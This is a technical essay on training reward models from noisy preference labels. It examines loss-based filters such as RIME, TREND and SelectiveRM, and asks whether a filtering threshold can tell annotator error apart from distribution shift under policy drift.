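Suppose 100 pairs each contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, and annotators flip 10 of the labels. Early in training, the 90 right labels outweigh the 10 wrong ones, so the reward model learns to reward correctness and soon predicts the right labels well. Fitting the wrong labels takes longer, because the model has to learn something peculiar to each of those 10 pairs, such as an unusual phrase. A large network eventually memorises every label, but for a period before that, the wrong labels have much larger losses than the right ones.

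Under the small-loss rule, developers train a model briefly on all the labels and then continue only on those with a small loss. Researchers adopted the rule because it worked in practice, and Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) later proved in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that it works under certain conditions. With two possible labels and a single flip rate ε, one condition is that ε is below one half. The other is that the model is close to the one that would minimise the average loss on unlimited noisy data. That ideal model gives every right label a probability of 1 − ε and every wrong one a probability of ε. Right labels therefore have smaller losses than wrong ones as long as each of the actual model's probabilities is off by less than ½ − ε. This margin is 0.4 for ε = 0.1 but only 0.1 for ε = 0.4, so the rule requires a more accurate model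 when more of the labels are wrong.

A network trained on a limited dataset may satisfy the second condition for only some examples. Gui and colleagues argue that the rule can still select a small, mostly clean set. They also recommend averaging each label's loss over training, because the loss fluctuates.

The proof assumes that every example has one true answer, but preference pairs often don't. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and nobody makes a mistake. A perfect reward model gives the labels for B a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. On a pair where everyone prefers A and annotators flip 10% of labels, the wrong labels have the same loss. A filter that drops both the real minority labels and the wrong ones makes the 90–10 pair look unanimous, so the estimated reward difference becomes too large. On a 55–45 pair, the two labels have losses of 0.60 and 0.80, so the filter will probably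 keep both, whether or not they were flipped.

### Deriving RIME's threshold

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed *RIME*, an early filter for preference labels collected while the policy keeps changing. They added it to PEBBLE, a widely used algorithm for training simulated robots from preferences between short clips. RIME calculates how large a label's loss must be to suggest that the label is flipped, rather than discarding a fixed share of labels.

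Assume that every clean label has a loss of at most ρ. If the reward model gives the correct label on some pair a probability of p, then

−ln p ≤ ρ, so p ≥ e^(−ρ).

Had an annotator flipped that label, the model would have given the recorded label a probability of 1 − p, which is at most 1 − e^(−ρ). Its loss would then be at least

−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)).

Cheng and colleagues state this result for the KL divergence between the label and the prediction, which equals the ordinary loss when the label marks one option as preferred. For ρ = 0.2, a flipped label has a loss of at least 1.71, so any label the model gives a probability above 18% must be clean.

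This bound relies on a very strong assumption. It separates clean labels from flipped ones only if ρ is below ln 2 (about 0.69), which means the model already gives every clean label a probability above one half. In that case, developers could remove every flipped label by discarding those to which the model gives a probability below one half. For larger ρ, the ranges of losses for clean and flipped labels overlap.

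In practice, nobody knows which labels are clean, so RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it accepted in the previous update, some of which may be flipped. RIME also replaces the exact bound with the approximation −ln ρ + ρ/2. At ρ = 0.2 the two agree to two decimal places, but the approximation reaches its minimum of 0.31 at ρ = 2 and then rises, while the exact bound keeps falling towards zero. This rise is useful at the start, when RIME sets ρ to infinity, because it makes the threshold infinite and RIME accepts the whole first batch.

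### Tolerance, reversal and a warm start

When the policy changes, the reward model may predict correct labels badly because it hasn't seen similar behaviour before. RIME therefore adds a tolerance to the threshold:

threshold = −ln ρ + ρ/2 + β_t · s_KL.

Here s_KL is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β_t is a weight that falls from 3 to 1 during training. Cheng and colleagues reason that unfamiliar data make the losses fluctuate, but this does not establish that a larger spread identifies unfamiliar data. With ρ = 0.2 and s_KL = 0.5, the threshold starts at 3.21 and ends at 2.21. RIME would therefore drop only labels with a predicted probability below 4% at first, and those below 11% by the end.

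The thresholds ended up much lower than this in two of the experiments, at 0.97 (a probability of 38%) on a walking task and 0.71 (49%) on a button-pressing task. By the end of training, the button-pressing filter was therefore discarding almost every label that the reward model disagreed with.

RIME reverses a label if its divergence exceeds 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, which means the reward model assigns that label a probability below 0.001. An average reward difference of 0.14 per step is enough to reach this threshold, because the model sums rewards between −1 and 1 over 50 time steps. RIME leaves labels between the two thresholds out of training but checks them again at later updates, so a label it dropped early can return.

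A filter that relies on a poor reward model discards the wrong labels, and training the model on the remaining labels may make the filter even worse. RIME's warm start is meant to prevent this. Before collecting any preferences, PEBBLE lets the robot explore and rewards it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward model to predict this exploration reward, so the model doesn't start from random values. The robot can then keep using its estimates of future reward when preference learning begins. PEBBLE normally resets these estimates, and performance drops. The exploration reward measures novelty, not people's preferences, so the warm start probably helps by preserving useful movement as well as by improving the filter.

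### How well RIME worked

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six simulated tasks: walking on two legs, running, walking on four legs, pressing a button, sweeping a ball into a hole and hammering. A program with access to the true reward labelled the pairs and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. Each algorithm had ten runs per task. RIME's average score over five flip rates was higher than PEBBLE's on every task except running, where RIME scored 602 and PEBBLE scored 605.

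At a flip rate of 30%, they also compared RIME with other ways of handling noise. The two walking tasks measure total reward and the other two measure the success rate:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, no filter | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| PEBBLE, dropping the largest losses | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
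| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

The third method, adaptive denoising training, drops the labels with the largest losses, and the share it drops grows during training. On Quadruped and Button Press it did nearly as well as RIME, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. But it had an advantage, because its maximum share of dropped labels was 30%, exactly the true flip rate, while RIME was run without any such figure.

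The adjustable threshold matters a great deal on Walker. With fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 1.3, the return ranged from 98 to 468, and only the threshold of 1.1 did better than no filter. The worst result likely occurred because a reward model that has learned nothing gives every label a loss of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject them all.

An ablation at the same flip rate, with five runs per setting, shows how much each component contributes:

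| Components | Walker | Button Press |
|---|---|---|
| None | 431 | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 25.8% |
| Dropping and reversing, no warm start | 457 | 64.7% |
| Warm start and reversing | 492 | 35.1% |
| Warm start and dropping | 693 | 51.4% |
| All three | 741 | 80.0% |

Without the warm start, filtering hardly helped on Walker but tripled the success rate on Button Press. The difference probably comes from the number of labels, which was 1,000 for Walker and 20,000 for Button Press. With many labels, a reward model can become accurate enough to identify the wrong ones even from a random start.

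RIME's gains at high flip rates also depended on extra labels. Cheng and colleagues used 500 labels for Walker when the flip rate was below 20% and 1,000 when it was higher. For Hammer they went from 20,000 to 80,000. When they kept the smaller budgets at a flip rate of 30%, the results were much less favourable:

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 230 | 493 |
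| Quadruped, 2,000 | 125 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 17.8% | 38.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 15.7% | 1.8% |

RIME lost its advantage on Quadruped and did worse than no filter on Hammer. PEBBLE's figure of 125 on Quadruped is the same as in the earlier comparison, where RIME had 4,000 labels. PEBBLE reached 165 when it also had 4,000 labels, so the earlier table probably overstates RIME's lead on that task.

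At high enough flip rates, extra labels don't keep RIME from failing. At a 45% flip rate on Walker, RIME scored 164 with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000, and Cheng and colleagues count both as failures. On the running task, they count it as failing at flip rates of 40% and above.

The simulated annotator suits a filter because, apart from the random flips, it always chooses the clip with the higher true reward, so there are no legitimate minority choices for RIME to discard. Its flip rate is also the same for every pair. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found that methods without a filter often do better when errors depend on the pair.

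A small test with people is harder to interpret. Five students who knew nothing about robotics labelled pairs of clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 100 labels per training run. They labelled pairs for RIME and PEBBLE in random order, without knowing which was which. Their choices disagreed with an expert's handwritten reward function almost 40% of the time, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

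This result would be surprising if these disagreements had been random flips, because 100 labels on close pairs would then be worth only about four clean ones, by the same factor as in loss correction. The students probably either disagreed with the reward function mostly on pairs where the two clips were about equally good, or had a slightly different idea of a good backflip. In either case, their labels were more useful than labels with the same rate of random errors.

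### Asking another reward model

If a filter accepts a wrong label, the reward model trains on it and its loss on that label falls, which makes the filter more likely to accept the label again. Some later methods try to break this cycle by having a different model choose the labels.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models at once. In each batch, the second model trains on the 60% of labels with the smallest losses under the first. The third trains on labels selected in the same way using the second, and the first on labels selected using the third. The models start from different random values and see the labels in different orders, so they shouldn't all make the same mistakes. The policy also learns to imitate one to three expert demonstrations per task, both before preference learning begins and throughout it.

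With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on each of three robot-arm tasks. Given the same demonstrations, PEBBLE and RIME either did about half as well or failed. On Button Press, TREND's three models succeeded about 40% of the time without demonstrations and about 90% with one. Much of TREND's success thus comes from the demonstrations, which have no flipped labels.

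Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which each model selected its own labels. On the hammering task, this did better than no filter but worse than passing labels between models. With the full method, TREND, about 80% of the labels used for training were right, even though annotators had flipped 40% of the original labels. So out of every 100 labels, TREND kept about 48 right and 12 wrong, and discarded 12 right and 28 wrong. The 60 selected labels would contain about five times as much information as the original 100 if the remaining errors were random, but they aren't entirely random because they fit another reward model's predictions.

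Choosing what share of labels to keep is a weak point of filtering. Keeping 60% is ideal when 40% are wrong, but if only 20% are wrong, it discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues found that performance can fall if the share is too high or too low, and suggest matching it to an estimate of how many labels are correct. This estimate can go out of date when the proportion of wrong labels changes between rounds.

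*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. In its method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, two reward models select training pairs for each other. Each picks the pairs with the smallest loss, which are those where it scores the response labeled as preferred furthest above the other. Training starts with the easiest pairs and moves on to harder ones, so that neither model gets too far ahead of the other.

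They flipped labels in three preference datasets and measured how often the reward models ranked new pairs correctly. The averages were:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary reward model | With the robust DPO correction | Collaborative Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

With 40% of labels flipped in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.4% on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, but only from 60.0% to 61.1% on held-out pairs from the same dataset. One possible reason is that some held-out labels are also wrong or reflect only slight preferences, so even a better reward model can't predict them much more accurately.

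Zhang and colleagues also examined the labels in the original data that had large or unstable losses. Some looked like misjudgements. Others, which they call ambiguous, had losses that varied a lot during training, and many of these were hard for people to decide too. A policy did better when its reward model was trained on only the half of the data with the most predictable labels, rather than on all of it. They therefore treat both misjudged and ambiguous pairs as noise. Doing so may be reasonable on a fixed dataset, but it becomes riskier as a policy improves and more of its pairs are close, because the filter would discard a growing share of the new labels. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead combines several specialised reward models, so that conflicting preferences don't have to fit a single one.

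Using several reward models doesn't help with mistakes that annotators make consistently. If most annotators prefer confident wrong answers, every model learns this preference, and the labels that look suspicious are those from the few annotators who noticed the error.

### Comparing similar answers or asking people

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, looks for labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. A fixed language model turns each answer into a vector. The mismatch between a recorded label on one answer and a prediction on another is the squared distance between the two answers' vectors plus the loss between the label and the prediction. SelectiveRM matches a chosen share of the labels to predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then trains only on those labels. A label that contradicts the predictions for all similar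 answers has a large mismatch with every prediction, so it tends to be left out.

SelectiveRM cut the squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 36%, from 0.089 to 0.057. Accounting for similarity between answers while matching every label gave 0.072, and discarding the labels that matched worst while ignoring similarity gave 0.062, so discarding labels mattered more than accounting for similarity. Co-Teaching, an older method in which two networks select examples for each other, reached 0.082. SelectiveRM works best when the share of labels it keeps is close to the true share of clean ones, so it needs an estimate of the noise rate. Pan and colleagues warn that it may fail if wrong labels follow a systematic pattern that resembles a real preference.

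All these methods handle a suspicious label without gathering new information about the pair. PrefVLM, the method in *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), instead sends some uncertain pairs to people. A vision-language model first labels pairs of robot clips by comparing their images with a written description of the task. PrefVLM then uses RIME's two thresholds. It accepts labels below the lower threshold, reverses those above the upper one, and asks people about a random selection of the pairs in between. The human labels train both the reward model and the vision-language model.

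On five robot-arm tasks, PrefVLM with 1,000 human labels did about as well as PEBBLE with 2,000. PrefVLM did worse when people labelled randomly chosen pairs instead of uncertain ones, but still better than PEBBLE with the same number of human labels. Filtering the vision-language model's labels without any human help failed. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the reward model learned the wrong preferences from the noisy labels, and the filter then amplified its errors.

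Ghosh and colleagues' experiments also show how a labeller can become outdated as the policy changes. People's labels on clips from an early, poor policy improved the vision-language model at first, but the success rate fell again as the policy improved. They prevented this by also training the model to predict which action the robot had taken between two images. This training requires no preference labels, so it can continue on new clips.

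### Filtering outputs instead of labels

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe PF-PPO, a method for language models that also uses a filter to cope with noise. It filters the outputs used to update the policy, leaving the reward model as it is and discarding no preference labels. The researchers noticed that when a reward model scored programs, very high and very low scores predicted whether the code worked more reliably than middling scores did.

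For each prompt, the policy writes several outputs and the reward model ranks them. One version of PF-PPO trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked outputs. Another takes half its training outputs from the top rank and half at random from the rest. The table shows the share of programming problems solved:

| Training outputs | HumanEval | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|
| One per prompt (ordinary PPO) | 78.1% | 25.2% |
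| Several per prompt, no filter | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| Best only | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| Best and worst | 82.4% | 30.4% |
| Best and random others | 82.9% | 33.0% |

About half of the improvement over ordinary PPO comes from generating several outputs per prompt. Training only on the best outputs does worse than ordinary PPO, probably because the policy also needs examples of what to avoid.

To choose a filter, Zhang and colleagues measure how well a straight line predicts true scores from rewards, using R². It was 0.89 without a filter, 0.95 when they kept only the best and worst outputs, and 0.45 when they kept only the best. R² was similar for policies from the start, middle and end of training, so policy drift didn't make the choice of filter outdated in this case. But R² also rises when the selected rewards are more spread out. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 everywhere,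 R² is 0.80 for rewards with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.94 for rewards with a standard deviation of 4. The increase is therefore only partial evidence that extreme rewards are more accurate.

PF-PPO can reduce the effect of uncertain rewards on the policy, but it can't correct a preference the reward model learned from wrong labels. If the reward model strongly overrates confident wrong answers, they will rank near the top and PF-PPO will select them for training.

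## Can a filtering threshold tell distribution shift from annotator error?

A filtering threshold alone can't tell distribution shift from annotator error, because a large loss shows that the reward model and the label disagree, but not which is wrong. When they disagree, the error is usually in the label if the output resembles the training data, and often in the reward model if it doesn't. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as repeated labels or expert checks, and each kind fails in some situations.

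### When a label contradicts the reward model

Suppose every pair has one clearly better output. Annotators pick the wrong one 20% of the time, the reward model ranks 5% of familiar pairs wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. A label contradicts the model only if either the annotator or the model is wrong, but not both. On familiar pairs, only the annotator is wrong 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% of the time, and only the model is wrong 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the time. A label that contradicts the model is therefore the annotator's mistake with probability 19/23, or about 0.83.

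Now the policy changes, and the reward model ranks 40% of the new pairs wrongly, while the annotators still mislabel 20%. Only the annotator is wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of pairs, and only the model is wrong on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, so the probability that a label contradicting the model is a mistake falls to 12/44, or 0.27. Under these assumptions, when the annotator and the model disagree, the one with the higher error rate is more likely to be wrong.

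Annotator error and distribution shift can produce the same loss. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 5%, the loss is 3.0 whether the pair is familiar or new. On familiar pairs the 5% is accurate, so developers should distrust the label. On new pairs the model is just as confident but is wrong 40% of the time, so they should keep the label. Any threshold on the loss will either keep both labels or remove both.

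Dropping every contradicting label on the new pairs raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 86%, but it also removes the labels that could have corrected the model. The filter keeps only labels that match the model's predictions, so on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, every remaining label is wrong. Reversing the contradicting labels would be worse, because all the labels would then match the model's predictions and only 60% would be correct.

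These figures depend on the assumptions. If annotators err on 35% of the pairs that the model gets wrong and on 10% of the rest, their overall error rate is still 20%, but the probability that a contradicting label is a mistake falls from 0.27 to 0.19. If annotators, like the model, err on 40% of the new pairs, and their errors are independent of the model's, the probability is 0.5. When the two outputs are close in quality, a contradicting label may accurately record a minority preference.

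### One equation with two unknowns

Applied to a single pair x, the earlier formula relates the recorded share of labels for A, s(x), to the true preference p(x) and the flip rate ε(x):

s(x) = ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x))·p(x).

Unlimited labels on the pair would reveal s(x), the share of labels favoring A, but not the share of people who truly prefer A or the rate at which annotators flip labels. If s(x) is 0.62, any flip rate from 0 to 0.38 fits, with the true share ranging from 0.62 to 1. Flip rates of 0.62 and above also fit, but then most people prefer B. Developers therefore can't tell which response most people prefer unless they assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

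The equation can also be written as

2s(x) − 1 = (1 − 2ε(x))·(2p(x) − 1).

The recorded margin is the annotators' reliability multiplied by the true margin, and the labels reveal only the product.

A reward model's loss doesn't provide independent information for telling distribution shift from annotator error, because the model's predictions come from the same kind of recorded labels. A filter adds the assumption that similar pairs have similar preferences, so labels on other pairs are evidence about the pair being filtered. This assumption is reasonable where the training data include many similar pairs, but policy drift leads to outputs for which there are few.

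Corrections that model the flip rate ε all rely on additional assumptions to determine it. For example, if ε is constant and everyone prefers the same output on some pairs, the share of labels favoring that output on those pairs is 1 − ε, which gives ε. But a policy that settles on one style produces fewer such pairs.

Knowing who gave each label helps too. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a trust value α and models the chance of preferring A to B as σ(α × reward difference). An α near zero means the annotator's labels carry no information, and a negative α means the annotator consistently prefers the worse output. The method learns these values together with the reward and doesn't need several annotators to label the same pair. However, multiplying every trust value and every reward by −1 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so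 the labels alone don't determine which of two opposite reward functions is correct. The method therefore needs reliable annotators to outnumber adversarial ones, and in simulations where they did, it found the right sign about 99% of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues point out that the method rates annotators by their agreement with the current reward model. Drift could therefore make a careful annotator look unreliable. In the example above, annotators who are right 80% of the time agree with the model on 77% of familiar pairs but only 56% of new ones. An annotator who received mostly new pairs would seem less reliable than an equally careful colleague. Assigning pairs at random would prevent this, but it wouldn't show whether a particular label is wrong.

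### What drift does to RIME's threshold

RIME assumes that every clean label has a loss of at most ρ. Drift breaks this assumption as soon as the reward model confidently misranks a new kind of behaviour. With ρ = 0.2, a correct label with a loss of 3.0 violates the assumption, and RIME excludes it because its loss is above the basic threshold of 1.71.

The tolerance for distribution shift that Cheng and colleagues added to RIME's threshold grows with the spread of the losses, but flipped labels also increase that spread. Suppose there is no drift and the model gives the right choice a probability of 95% on nearly every pair, so that correct labels have a loss of 0.05 and flipped ones a loss of 3.0. The standard deviation of the losses is 0.88 if annotators flip 10% of the labels and 1.35 if they flip 30%. With ρ = 0.2, set by a few less certain pairs, and the tolerance at its final, lowest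 weight, the threshold is 2.59 at the 10% flip rate and 3.06 at 30%. RIME would therefore drop all the flipped labels at the lower rate but accept them all at the higher one. At the next update, the accepted labels would raise ρ to 3.0, the threshold would fall to 1.75, and RIME would drop them again.

Reversal carries a larger risk because, if the model is confidently wrong about new behaviour, RIME turns a correct label into a wrong one and trains on it. Reversal also makes the model's predictions more confident, which Cheng and colleagues see as an advantage. On unfamiliar clips, this added confidence would push more of the correct labels past the threshold for reversal.

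RIME's query selection may offer some protection against discarding correct labels. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the annotator labelled pairs on which several reward models disagreed. Such pairs tend to be unfamiliar, but if the filter uses the models' average prediction, the disagreement keeps that average moderate and the loss fairly small. The filter is most likely to discard a correct label when all the models are confidently wrong about a pair. This selection rule seldom chooses such pairs, so it also seldom obtains the labels that would expose the error.

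### A test with errors that depend on the pair

Li and colleagues tested RIME with mistakes that follow a pattern. A program that knew the true reward labelled pairs of robot clips, and the researchers then flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels according to one of these rules:

- Similarity noise affects pairs of clips that resemble each other. One version compares the clips' states and actions directly, and another compares shorter encodings from a neural network.
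- Magnitude noise depends on how much the clips differ in the size of certain movements or forces, such as the torque on the robot's joints. The idea is that forceful motion looks unstable and confuses people.
- Margin-dependent noise affects the pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar scores.
- Hybrid noise combines the margin with similarity or magnitude.

They also tried an adversarial rule that flips the labels most likely to get past RIME's filter. The six tasks were the same as in the original RIME experiments, with five runs per setting. These are some of the final returns with 30% of labels flipped, next to those of PEBBLE, the same algorithm without a filter:

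| Noise | Running: RIME | Running: PEBBLE | Button Press: RIME | Button Press: PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 473 | 466 | 2,782 | 259 |
| Similarity | 381 | 399 | 1,306 | 744 |
| Magnitude | 440 | 307 | 3,477 | 290 |
| Margin-dependent | 182 | 322 | 865 | 518 |
| Similarity and margin | 295 | 514 | 1,124 | 513 |

Over all tasks and flip rates, RIME did worse with patterned noise than with uniform noise in 114 of 156 comparisons, and worse with margin-dependent noise in 19 of 24. Li and colleagues take a lower return to mean that the noise is harder to detect, but it could also mean that the same number of mistakes does more damage. The Button Press results help separate these explanations. Without a filter, similarity and margin-dependent noise did less damage than uniform noise, probably because confusing two similar clips does little harm. With the filter, they did more damage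 than uniform noise, so RIME seems to have missed many of these mistakes.

RIME handled magnitude noise better than uniform noise in 15 of 24 settings. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can detect that labels on high-torque clips are unreliable. But RIME's rule uses only the loss, so a more likely reason is that clips with very different torques often differ clearly in reward too, and a wrong label on such a pair has a large loss. A hybrid of magnitude and margin noise was harder than uniform noise in all 12 settings tested. The researchers tuned the balance between its two parts separately for each setting, so this result probably overstates how hard such noise usually is.

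Li and colleagues conclude that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. But they compared RIME with three such methods, so even if all four were equally good, RIME would fail to come first 75% of the time. The filter does better in a direct comparison with PEBBLE. Under patterned noise, PEBBLE had the higher final return in 18 of 28 settings on the running task, but in only 21 of 104 on the other five tasks. Some of these results may also reflect the experimental set-up. On Walker with 30% uniform flips, Li and colleagues report scores of 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE, whereas Cheng and colleagues had reported 741 and 431.

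The adversarial rule usually harmed RIME more than uniform flips did, but on Walker RIME performed better under the adversarial rule at every flip rate. The filter is most likely to accept a false label when the model already assigns that label substantial probability. This often happens on close pairs, where a mistake matters less.

Errors from vision-language models were similarly uneven. When a small model labelled images of a cart balancing a pole, 46% of its labels were wrong, yet the policy still learned the task fairly well. When labels were flipped uniformly at the same rate, the policy failed completely. The model mostly erred on images in which the pole stood at nearly the same angle. In a harder task, pushing a ball into a goal, even the largest model got 30% of labels wrong and no policy succeeded. In one case, the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in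 the goal.

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't rely on the loss. They knew the mistakes were on pairs of similar clips, so they gave the most similar pairs less weight or left them out. When they also knew the flip rate, this consistently beat RIME on Walker. When they didn't, they trained on only the less similar half of the pairs, which helped at flip rates of 30% and 40%. Information about where annotators err is the kind of outside assumption the equation above requires.

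These experiments don't measure the effect of drift, because in every run the policy generated its own clips and there was no comparison with clips from a fixed policy. A lower return could therefore come from mistakes that are hard to detect, from a reward model that fails on new behaviour, or from both. Margin-dependent noise complicates this further because it depends on the reward model's scores, so the mislabelled pairs change whenever the model does. Real annotators don't see those scores, so their mistakes could follow this pattern only if people also find it hard to choose between clips with similar scores.

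### Correct labels that are hard to learn

Research on image classification shows how filters lose correct labels. In *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that an example can have a large loss because its label is wrong or because the model has rarely trained on examples like it. They took two image datasets with ten classes each and removed 99% of the images from five classes, so that those five together made up about 1% of all images. They then changed 10% to 40% of the labels. The rare classes made up only 0.00% to 0.17% of the examples that five existing methods selected for training.

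Their own method averages each example's loss over time and then subtracts a bonus, similar to the uncertainty bonus in dueling bandits, that is larger for examples it has seldom selected. The bonus lets the method train on an example with a large loss, and if the loss then falls, the label was probably right. The method raised the share of rare classes to between 0.28% and 0.60%, still well below 1%. On handwritten digits with 10% of labels changed, it was nearly 30 points more accurate than the other methods. For a reward model, a bonus like this would give new kinds of output a chance to influence training. The bonus has to be small, because a network can memorise a wrong label when it trains on it, which also makes the loss fall.

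Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, select labels by how predictions change during training instead of by how large the loss is. They trained a network on photographs with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong. Some correctly labelled dogs had losses as large as those of cats labelled "dog". But for the dogs, the network's confidence in "dog" rose faster than its confidence in any other class. For the cats, confidence in "cat" rose slightly faster than confidence in "dog". Their method therefore accepts a label if its lead in confidence over every other class tends to grow. Adding this rule to a filter based on loss increased the share of correct labels that the filter kept from 69% to 82%, on average over four kinds of noise.

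They explain that the rule works because correct labels on similar examples push the network in the same direction, while random mistakes push it in many different directions. The rule should therefore fail when people repeatedly make the same mistake, such as labelling trucks as cars, because those wrong labels also reinforce each other. Annotators who regularly approve confident wrong answers would have the same effect on a reward model. The rule also requires tracking each label over many passes through the data (the network trained for 30 passes before selection began), so it would be of little use for a reward model trained on each comparison only once or twice.

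Filters sometimes cope well with errors that depend on the example. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared ten methods on seven medical datasets. On tissue images with half of the labels wrong, they found:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| Dependent on the image | 76.3% | 89.6% |

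Co-Teaching reduced accuracy with random errors and raised it by 13 points with errors that depended on the image. Li and colleagues usually found the opposite, but with a different kind of noise. In the experiment with the 13-point gain, the image determined which of eight wrong classes replaced the right one, but not how likely a mistake was. A preference label has only one wrong value, so this kind of noise would flip labels almost uniformly. Ma and colleagues found that existing methods lost much of their accuracy on datasets with real annotation errors and uneven classes, partly because the methods handle hard examples badly.

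### Drift detectors and noisy labels

Drift detectors monitor a stream of data and raise an alarm when its distribution seems to have changed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes real drift, in which the relation between inputs and labels changes, from virtual drift, another name for covariate shift. Some detectors track a model's error rate, and others compare the inputs themselves.

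An error-rate detector has the same weakness as a filtering threshold. It counts disagreements between predictions and labels, but the count doesn't show whether the prediction or the label is wrong. DDM, a popular detector, is based on the assumption that a classifier's error falls as it learns, and it signals drift when the error rises enough. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak, 2021) describes the threshold for this rise as a three-sigma rule.

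Suppose developers apply such a rule to batches of 1,000 preference labels. In the opening example, 23% of labels on familiar pairs contradict the reward model, so the alarm threshold, three standard errors higher, is 27%. If annotators become careless and flip 30% of labels instead of 20%, contradictions rise to 32% and trigger a false alarm, since the reward model is as good as before. If the annotators stay the same and the model's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, contradictions rise only to 26%, which is usually too little to trigger the alarm. The same decline in the model would easily have triggered it if the labels were perfect, so label noise can also hide real failures.

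Detectors that compare inputs don't need labels, and Khan and Sadaoui describe them as often more robust to noise but more prone to false alarms. In RLHF, they would raise an alarm in almost every round because training is meant to change the policy's outputs. Developers already know about that change and need to find out whether the reward model still ranks the outputs correctly.

A more promising approach is to try several responses and see which works best. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, prove that no single detection threshold is best for every dataset, model and way of adapting. They also prove that even perfect detection may not give the best accuracy, since adapting to a very slight change can make a model forget useful knowledge. After an alarm, their algorithm compares three models on the next batches: one that adapted to the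 data just before the alarm, one that adapts now, and one that doesn't adapt. The most accurate model takes over and determines the new threshold. On a dataset of airline flights, this reduced alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%.

Developers could use the same idea to check a filter by training one reward model with the disputed labels and one without them, then comparing both on new, unfiltered labels. Suppose the first ranks 80% of new pairs correctly and the second 60%. If annotators flip 20% of labels at random, the models match 68% and 56% of the new labels. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but about 200 labels would normally be enough to detect it. The comparison would fail if annotators kept making the same mistakes, because the model that had learned those mistakes would score higher.

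### Evidence that can separate the causes

Repeated labels are the most direct check. If five annotators each err 20% of the time and do so independently, their majority is wrong on only 5.8% of pairs. The table gives the probability that the people are wrong when they contradict the reward model, if the model errs on 5% of familiar pairs and 40% of new ones:

| Evidence against the reward model | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
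|---|---|---|
| One label | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Majority of five labels | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Five identical labels | 0.02 | Below 0.01 |
| One expert who errs 5% of the time | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Labelling every pair five times is expensive, so developers might relabel only the pairs whose original label contradicts the model. They should then collect five new labels for each of these pairs and exclude the original, because it was selected for disagreeing with the model.

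The calculation fails if annotators share mistakes. Suppose half of the 20% error rate comes from pairs that every annotator mislabels and the rest from independent mistakes. The majority of five is then wrong on 11% of pairs, and adding annotators cannot reduce this below 10%. A divided vote may also reflect different preferences rather than mistakes.

Experts may notice flaws in answers that ordinary annotators miss. One dataset in Ma and colleagues' benchmark has 3,100 retinal photographs graded by community health workers, with an expert consensus providing the correct grades. Having experts check that many preference labels in every round would be expensive, but developers can decide whether to trust a filter by having them check a sample of the disputed labels. With 100 labels chosen at random, the estimated share that are wrong has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which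 is easily small enough to distinguish 83% from 27%. But experts can also miss flaws, or have different tastes from the people the policy is meant to serve, which may be why the students in the backflip test disagreed with the expert so often.

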